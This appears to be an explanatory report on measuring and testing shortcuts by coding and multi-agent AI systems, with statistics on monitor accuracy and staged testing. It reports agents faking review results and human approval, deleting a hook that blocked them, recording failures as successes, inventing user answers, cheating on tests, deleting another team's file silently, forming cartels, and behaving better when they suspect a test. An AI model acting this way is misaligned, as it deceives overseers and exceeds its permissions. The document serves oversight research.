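In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Fable drafted detailed instructions for judging a transcript on each behaviour, and the researchers revised them by hand. They then tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of human labels. Before deciding whether to overturn a severe verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case that the behaviour was absent. The researchers reviewed the disagreements, revised the instructions again,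 and used Claude Opus 5 as the judge.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of around 2 percent for each behaviour in the study's summary applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, the rate is about 1 percent. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules, while many other sessions had no review to evade. Evasion could therefore be more common in a system like the billing repair, where every run has a required check.

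Several cases resemble shortcuts in a designed workflow. Some agents said that a review had passed before it finished, or invented a person's approval. Others wrote entries in a log that only independent agents were supposed to edit. One orchestrator had instructions to coordinate and leave the coding to others. When a small program blocked it from making changes directly, it deleted the program's trigger. Another saw that a subagent had failed, did the work itself and recorded the subagent's task as a success.

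In another session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved the answers as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would follow. Anyone reading only the file would have found a complete record of a conversation that never took place, but the trace contained the empty tool results.

The judge is weakest at detecting omissions. A false statement appears in one place, but the judge has to search the entire transcript to establish that an agent never started a review. The researchers decided not to measure laziness, partly for this reason. When a step is required, a program can easily detect that it was skipped by searching the whole trace for the corresponding event.

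Models that read traces are more useful when they must cite evidence. In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent read 100 traces and identified all 44 that contained a planted failure in how agents worked together. With a structured report format, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that a person could locate in the trace, compared with 42 of 87 with a simple request for an audit. Such citations let a person check a finding without rereading the whole run, though they don't prove that the finding is right.

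Sanayei and colleagues automate part of this checking. In their system, Sauron, one model proposes a claim and the place in the trace or final state that supports it. A separate check retrieves the original text from that place. If the claim concerns an exact value, a program compares the claim with the text. Otherwise, another model judges the claim from that text alone. The system accepts a verdict only if confirmed claims support it.

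On 411 requirements about how agents had worked, Sauron scored 0.97 on F1, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. A competing system that could inspect the final state but not the trace scored 0.90. Sauron cost about $3 per run, or 12 cents per requirement. At that price, checking three requirements in the billing repair would cost about 35 cents, slightly more than the repair itself. A designer might therefore use such a system only on a random sample and on runs whose cost looks unusual.

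### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when shortcuts are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 runs contain a shortcut, and that a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the honest runs. It flags 180 of the 200 shortcuts and 490 of the 9,800 honest runs. Only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27 percent, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

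where b is the share of runs with a shortcut, s the share of those that the detector catches (its sensitivity), and f the share of honest runs that it flags. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Sensitivity of 99 percent | 198 | 490 | 29% |
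| False alarms on 1 percent of honest runs | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Shortcuts in only 0.1 percent of runs | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Either of two independent detectors is enough | 198 | 956 | 17% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few shortcuts. False alarms may partly explain the disagreements about safety in *ShellBench*. Runs failed only 6 percent of the individual safety requirements, so even a fairly good judge would mark many requirements as failed when the run had met them.

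Requiring two detectors to agree works well only if they make different mistakes. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 245 false alarms remain and only 40 percent of flags are correct. Two language models reading the same transcript with the same instructions will probably share many mistakes. In the Transluce study, the second model also saw the first one's judgement, so it was not an independent check. A language model reading the transcript and a rule applied to the trace are likely to fail for different reasons.

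People can respond to a clear rule violation without waiting for a model to find the run suspicious too. If the log is reliable and contains no verdict from the billing verifier, the step is missing, and a second detector doesn't need to confirm it. Agreement between detectors matters for uncertain findings, such as whether a summary exaggerates. If a person needs ten minutes to read each flagged run, the original 670 flags take about 112 hours, while the 187 on which two independent detectors agree take about 31. Requiring agreement also raises the number of missed shortcuts from 20 to 38.

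Reading random unflagged runs is a poor way to find missed shortcuts. In the original example, 9,330 unflagged runs contain 20 of them, so reading 100 gives only about a 19 percent chance of finding any. The designer can measure sensitivity better with transcripts known to contain shortcuts, and can make some by altering copies of real traces. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, released because developers had few ways of measuring how accurate their monitors were.

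A designer who wants only the overall rate of shortcuts can estimate it without reading every flagged run:

estimated rate = (share of runs flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the original example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the detector flags 6 percent of honest runs rather than 5, the same number of flags gives a shortcut rate of only 0.8 percent.

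### What to do about a finding

Before responding to an apparent shortcut, the designer should rule out a harness fault and check whether somebody authorised the shortcut. A sensible test, from the Transluce instructions, is whether the user named it or approved it after the agent explained it. A remark such as "just get it done" does not count as authorisation.

If the step protects somebody, the designer should restore it and deal with the work that went through without it. In the billing repair, the verifier should test every change that went live without a verdict, because enforcing the step from now on will not correct bills that customers have already received. Better prompts may not be enough to restore the step. In the payment system, ten models still skipped confirmations after the researchers improved the prompts and added coded rules for other problems.

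How the harness responds to a broken rule also affects compliance. Elkoussy and Perez had the harness block a forbidden call with a warning, but allow the call if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance in five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations gave lower compliance than the warning in six of the seven, because the agent lost the chance to recover. A warning that the agent can override is too weak for the billing verifier. The harness should refuse to start the summariser without a verdict, but let the planner call the verifier and continue.

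The designer may instead allow the departure if tests indicate that skipping the step is safe and the people who rely on the step agree. The designer then has to add the exception to both the workflow and the checking rules. If 5 percent of runs only correct a spelling mistake and skip the verifier, as the exception allows, a checker that still uses the old rule will raise 500 false alarms in 10,000 runs.

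When many runs depart from the workflow in the same way, the workflow itself may need to change. In the payment system, all the hidden departures followed the same path and came after direct requests such as "Process my payment". The models apparently treated the request as confirmation. If its auditors accept the change, the company could show the amount and the card on the screen where the customer makes the request, so that the request also serves as confirmation.

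A better design can also handle a step that agents often neglect. In *ShellBench*'s restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but 331 runs failed only because the answer did not name the files the choice was based on. The harness already has a list of the files the agent opened and could attach it to the answer. Opening a file does not prove that the agent relied on it, so a designer who needs the agent's reasons would still have to ask for them.

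## Testing for shortcuts before deployment

Tests can reveal some shortcuts before deployment, whereas checking traces finds a shortcut only after an agent has taken it, when a wrong refund may already have reached a customer. Tests work best when the designer knows what agents gain from a shortcut and gives them a real chance to take it. Tests are much less reliable for rare shortcuts and for behaviour that appears only in large groups of agents.

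### Listing the likely shortcuts

To predict shortcuts, the designer can start with each agent's goal and the steps that stand in its way. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer with two agents. One has to keep products in stock, and the other has to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. When the cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Anyone who knew the stock agent's goal and the approval rule could have predicted this.

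The next table lists likely shortcuts in the billing repair and what a test needs in order to reveal each one.

| Shortcut | Tokens saved | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The planner skips the verifier | 6,000 | A harness that lets the summariser start without a verdict |
| The verifier approves without checking | 5,500 | A planted wrong refund |
| The planner writes both changes itself | 10,000 | Permission for the planner to edit code |
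| Executor 2 handles only the three customers in the tests | Depends on the repair | Tests that the executor can read, and hidden tests with other customers |
| The summariser leaves out its note | 2,000 | A harness that accepts a run without the note |

The shortcut that saves the most isn't necessarily the most urgent one to test. A planner saves more by writing both changes itself than by skipping the verifier, but skipping the verifier lets wrong refunds through.

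### Giving agents a real chance to take the shortcut

A test harness that always calls the verifier can't show whether the planner would skip it, so the test copy has to make skipping possible. If code in the real system will prevent skipping, the designer should focus more of the testing on shortcuts that remain possible, such as a verifier that runs but doesn't check anything.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants ways to cheat in an existing set of coding and command-line tasks. Since the researchers know exactly what using each one looks like, a program can record every use without anyone judging the transcript. In the billing repair, the designer could leave the verifier's sample accounts in a folder that Executor 2 can open, and have the harness log every access. Opening the folder may be harmless, so the designer should also check whether the refund code works for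 accounts outside the sample.

The test tasks also have to be hard enough that a shortcut would save the agent effort. An agent that can fix a spelling mistake in one line has little to gain by cheating, so a test made up of such repairs would probably reveal few shortcuts.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the designer enlarges the team, rewrites the prompt and makes verification require more resources, and the planner then skips the verifier more often. Any of the three changes could be the cause. A better test compares a baseline with versions that each change one thing.

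| What changes | Baseline | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the intended path | Verification takes 6,000 tokens | Verification takes 12,000 tokens because the tests print longer reports |
| What agents know about acceptance | Nothing | "The planner accepts any change that passes the tests" |
| Team size | Two executors | Eight executors, each with as much work as before |
| Other agents' visible work | An empty notes file | A notes file with one accepted shortcut |

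Vaid could identify causes of cheating because most of those experiments changed a single sentence, label or file.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, varying only the instructions. In each challenge, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing software's files. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, and in a harsher version also listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. The rate of cheating across all runs fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

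Four models cheated more after a warning, though some of these increases may be due to chance. The 1,518 traces work out at one run for each combination of model, task and prompt, so each model's cheating rate under a given prompt is based on 23 runs, and one extra cheat raises it by more than four percentage points. The warnings also changed how models cheated, from searching the web to probing the testing software. A test that logged only web searches would have exaggerated the improvement, so the designer should look for shortcuts besides the planted one.

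One change can also alter the effect of another. In Vaid's work, for instance, warnings from teammates had much less effect once a cheat was labelled "accepted". Testing every combination of the four changes above would take 16 versions. A smaller plan uses six: the baseline, each change on its own, and all four together. The designer should also test the combination that will go live, if it isn't one of these six.

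### Writing down the prediction first

Five shortcuts and four changes give 20 comparisons. If none of the changes has any effect and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. So a designer who looks through the results for an interesting effect will probably find one even if none exists.

Before the first run, the designer should write down what counts as a shortcut, how many runs there will be, and how often they expect the shortcut in each version. Suppose the designer expects the planner to skip the verifier in 5 percent of runs when verification takes 6,000 tokens and in 20 percent when it takes 12,000. If both rates turn out to be about 5 percent, the number of tokens is probably not the reason, and a verifier that uses fewer tokens won't solve the problem. Without the written prediction, the designer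 could easily explain either result afterwards.

### How many runs are enough

A test without any shortcuts still leaves room for a fairly high rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Runs without a shortcut | Highest rate not ruled out | Cases in 100,000 deployed runs | Cost of the test |
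|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $90 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | $300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $900 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $9,000 |

The costs assume 30 cents per billing repair. The third column gives an upper limit, so 300 clean runs are compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,000 shortcuts in deployment. A single shortcut in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the shortcut rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

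The calculation also assumes that the designer notices every shortcut. If a detector catches only 80 percent of them and finds none in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.25 percent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to find cheating in transcripts, tests that model against known examples, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

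For very rare shortcuts, Reid and colleagues recommend stress-testing the system rather than repeating ordinary runs many times. The designer could make the tests slow, withhold a file that the verifier needs, or add a faulty executor. If the planner then skips the verifier, the designer knows that this can happen and under what conditions. The designer still doesn't know how often it happens in ordinary use, because the test conditions were deliberately difficult.

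### Why many agents may count as few trials

The formula treats each trial as independent, but agents on the same team read a shared record. In the DeepMind swarm, the cheating began with a flaw that one agent found. If that agent had missed it, perhaps none of the 100 would have cheated. A swarm of 100 agents is therefore much weaker evidence than 100 separate runs.

Statisticians often correct for this with an effective number of trials:

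n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the total number of agents, m the number in each team, and ρ the correlation between teammates, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all behave alike). Suppose 30 teams of ten agents take no shortcuts. If ρ is 0, there are 300 trials and the limit is 1 percent per agent. If ρ is 0.5, there are effectively 55 trials and the limit is about 5.3 percent. If ρ is 1, there are effectively 30 trials and the limit is 9.5 percent. These figures are rough. Because a test without any shortcuts can't be used to estimate ρ, it is safest to count teams instead of agents.

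Separate teams still share a model, so they may make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Copies of one model probably agree even more often. If the billing verifier tends to approve February refunds without checking them, it will do so in every team, and thousands of test runs on complaints from June will not reveal the problem.

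Runs may also share outside conditions. Suppose a software update breaks the test program on one day in 200, so that every verifier on that day approves changes without running the tests. A designer who does all the test runs on one day has a 99.5 percent chance of missing the problem, whether there are 300 runs or 30,000. If the system handles 500 repairs a day, all 500 are approved untested on the day of the update. Anderson warns that some feature of a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, and recommends that an agent's monitor be a different model, ideally from another model family.

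The test runs should therefore cover different complaints, dates and states of the software. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompts, without changing their meaning, to see whether the behaviour changes. They treat an agent with a new prompt or an extra tool as effectively a different agent, so the limits in the table no longer apply to it.

### What designers can predict

Designers can predict some shortcuts from the reward used in training. If training rewards an orchestrator for starting subagents, as Moonshot's did for a while, idle subagents are an obvious risk. With the reward that Jha and colleagues used, the designer can calculate the error rate below which skipping the billing verifier earns more reward than using it. From this, the designer can tell what training will favour, but has to test the trained agent to find out how often it skips the check.

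Experiments have also found causes that repeatedly lead to shortcuts. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a cheat that had been accepted affected every OpenAI model but not Claude Opus 5.5. A designer can therefore predict the direction of such an effect more confidently than its size, and has to measure it again for a new model.

Testing agents in groups has revealed problems in time to fix them. Anderson describes a case from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing businesses. In this market, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training to help its models resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company removed both from the training of Opus 4.8. These aren't all shortcuts, but the case suggests that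 multi-agent tests can help trace group behaviour to a cause.

Once a behaviour is known, testers can look for it in the next model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test run before the model's public release. A language model simulated the whole environment, so the attacks harmed nobody. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test gave early warning about the new model, but AISI knew to look for this behaviour because earlier models had already attacked real targets during evaluations.

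### How group size changes the outcome

A shortcut that is rare in one agent can be likely in a large group. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw in the grader, and the agents search independently, the chance that at least one of N agents finds it is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a way to cheat, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent for ten agents and 63 percent for 100. One discovery may be enough for cheating to spread if the other agents can copy it. A designer could therefore test a single agent 300 times, see no cheating, and still face a better than even chance that an agent in a swarm of 100 will cheat.

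This calculation assumes that agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that even agents' preferences can change in a group. In their game, two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. No agent sees the whole group or is told to reach agreement, but the group usually settles on one word.

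Running thousands of language models through this game would be expensive, so the researchers simulated the groups instead. Each agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states, which let them measure how likely a model was to choose each word in every state and run the simulations from these probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, and checked the simulations against games played by the models themselves.

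One of the pairs was "White" and "African". A single GPT-4o agent had almost no initial preference between the two, but groups increasingly settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance agreements at the start can decide the outcome in a small group. In a large group, they tend to cancel out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome instead. Testing an agent with an empty memory cannot detect that bias.

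Increasing the number of agents can reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A designer who tests groups of three and five therefore can't assume the trend will continue to 50.

Choosing a word is very different from skipping a check, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Every group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other, which isn't the case in a workflow with fixed roles. The results are good evidence that group size can matter, but they give no threshold for shortcuts. There is some hope for prediction, because Flint and colleagues worked out the behaviour of large groups from measurements of single agents, but they had to measure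 the agents in every state of memory. An agent that repairs billing software can encounter too many situations to measure them all, so the designer should test the team at its intended size, and at larger sizes if it may grow.

Designers can't assume that model developers have already tested for shortcuts in multi-agent systems. According to Anderson, the reports that developers publish with new models contain almost no multi-agent tests. The exceptions are Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities for Claude Opus 5.

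### When agents suspect a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects someone is testing it. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose that a billing planner suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of test runs and never skips the verifier in those, but skips it in 10 percent of the others. The measured skip rate would be 0.4 percent. If the planner rarely suspects a test in deployment, the rate there would be close to 10 percent. More test runs would make the 0.4 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the deployment rate.

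The designer could look only at runs that show no sign of suspicion, but at this rate that would leave 12 runs out of 300. Even if none of the 12 contained a shortcut, the true rate of shortcuts could be as high as 22 percent. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down.

The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how many tests give a wrong result, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. An ordinary billing complaint may also look less like a test than an alignment evaluation does. Designers can reduce suspicion by using copies of past complaints with the real prompts, tools and project files. They can also run the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that this is a test. If the shortcut rate differs, the planner's behaviour depends on what it believes about testing, and the designer should not rely on the lower rate. An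 unchanged rate is only mildly reassuring, because the planner may have suspected a test in both versions.

### How much models differ

The choice of model can matter more than any change to the prompt. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

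The cheating test covers 20 models, with rates ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company can also differ a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, although their reports are dated only six days apart. A company that replaces the model in its billing system, even with a closely related one, should therefore repeat its tests.

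Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in many of them, or that it cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the others. The second would be a serious problem for a designer whose system resembles that scenario.

The tracker tests individual agents on tasks, not teams in a workflow, so it does not measure whether a planner skips a verifier, whether a verifier relies on an executor's checks, or whether a cheat spreads through a shared record. A designer can use it to choose which models to try, but not to forecast how many of 100,000 billing repairs will contain a shortcut.

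### From simulation to limited deployment

The Gradient Institute, the research organisation behind both of the reports by Reid and colleagues, recommends testing a system in stages that gradually expose more people to its mistakes. The 2025 guide describes four stages, which would look like this for the billing repair:

| Stage | Billing repair |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Agents repair a small invented billing program, while the designer varies prices, prompts and team size |
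| Sandbox | Agents work on a full copy of the real software and past complaints, cut off from customers |
| Pilot | Agents handle a limited number of real complaints, and a developer approves every change |
| Full deployment | Agents handle all complaints, while the company monitors traces and collects reports of problems |

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues add that early tests should have few agents and few possible actions, and that the designer should expand both only as confidence in the safeguards grows. They also suggest introducing faults between agents, such as a missing subagent, a late reply or two tools that return conflicting results. A late reply would be a useful test for the billing repair, because a planner might go on without waiting for the verdict.

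The stages are necessary because each test has limited validity, meaning how far its results support the conclusion that someone wants to draw. The 2025 guide distinguishes five kinds:

| Kind of validity | Question about the billing test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test complaints include every important kind of repair? |
| Criterion | Do shortcut rates in the test predict those in real use? |
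| Construct | Does the presence of a verdict really measure whether the verifier checked anything? |
| External | Will agents behave the same way with real software and longer runs? |
| Consequential | Who will suffer if the company relies on the test and it is wrong? |

A test can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Counting a verifier's verdicts is easy and precise, but it has poor construct validity if the verifier approves changes without opening a file. Using a small invented program allows thousands of tests but reduces external validity.

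To allow for such weaknesses, the guide proposes multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. If the planner skips the verifier in 2 percent of simulated runs and the factor is 3, the company should prepare for 6 percent in deployment. The factor should be larger when the real environment is complex and smaller when experience suggests the simulation is accurate. The guide offers no data for setting the factor, so choosing it is a matter of judgement. The method also fails when no shortcuts appear in simulation, because the result is then zero whatever the factor. Multiplying the upper limit on the failure rate makes more sense. After 300 clean runs that limit is 1 percent, so a factor of 3 gives 3 percent.

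A pilot can miss some problems between agents because, according to the guide, close human supervision can hide them until people step back. For example, if a developer notices a missing verdict and asks the planner to call the verifier, the final trace will contain the check even though the planner initially skipped it. The company should therefore record what the planner did before the developer intervened.

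The developers who approve changes also need testing. The 2026 report recommends slipping known errors into their queue and measuring how many they catch at the workload they will have after deployment. A developer who catches nine of ten wrong refunds with an hour to spare may catch far fewer with 50 changes waiting.

### Comparing the forecast with what happens

The most direct way to judge these tests would be to publish a forecast of the shortcut rate, deploy the system, and count the shortcuts, but most of the available evidence is less direct. Kouremetis compares the new results with earlier audits of the same cybersecurity challenges. One earlier audit found cheating in 3.4 percent of successful runs, while the new test found it in 37.1 percent. Differences in the models and in how carefully people looked for cheating may explain much of the gap. Still, a forecast based on the earlier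 figure would have been far too low for the new models, even though it would only have been predicting the result of another test, not behaviour in deployment.

Reports from real use rarely contain enough information to calculate how often agents take shortcuts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the number of runs without an incident is unknown. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic failure than about a quietly skipped check. Reid and colleagues consider data on real failures scarce for similar reasons, and describe a "wide validity gap" between tests and deployment. They say that, as of mid-2026, few of the organisations they consulted had deliberately connected several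 agents, so there was little experience to learn from.

A company can make the comparison for its own system. Suppose the planner skips the verifier in 3 of 1,000 sandbox runs and in 10 of 500 pilot runs. If the true rates were the same, chance would make the pilot rate higher by this much only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. The company should then find out what differs before it expands the system. The real complaints may be harder, or the planner may have detected that the sandbox was a test. If the rates agree, the company has some reason to trust its sandbox for the next version of the prompt, but less for a new model or a larger team of agents.
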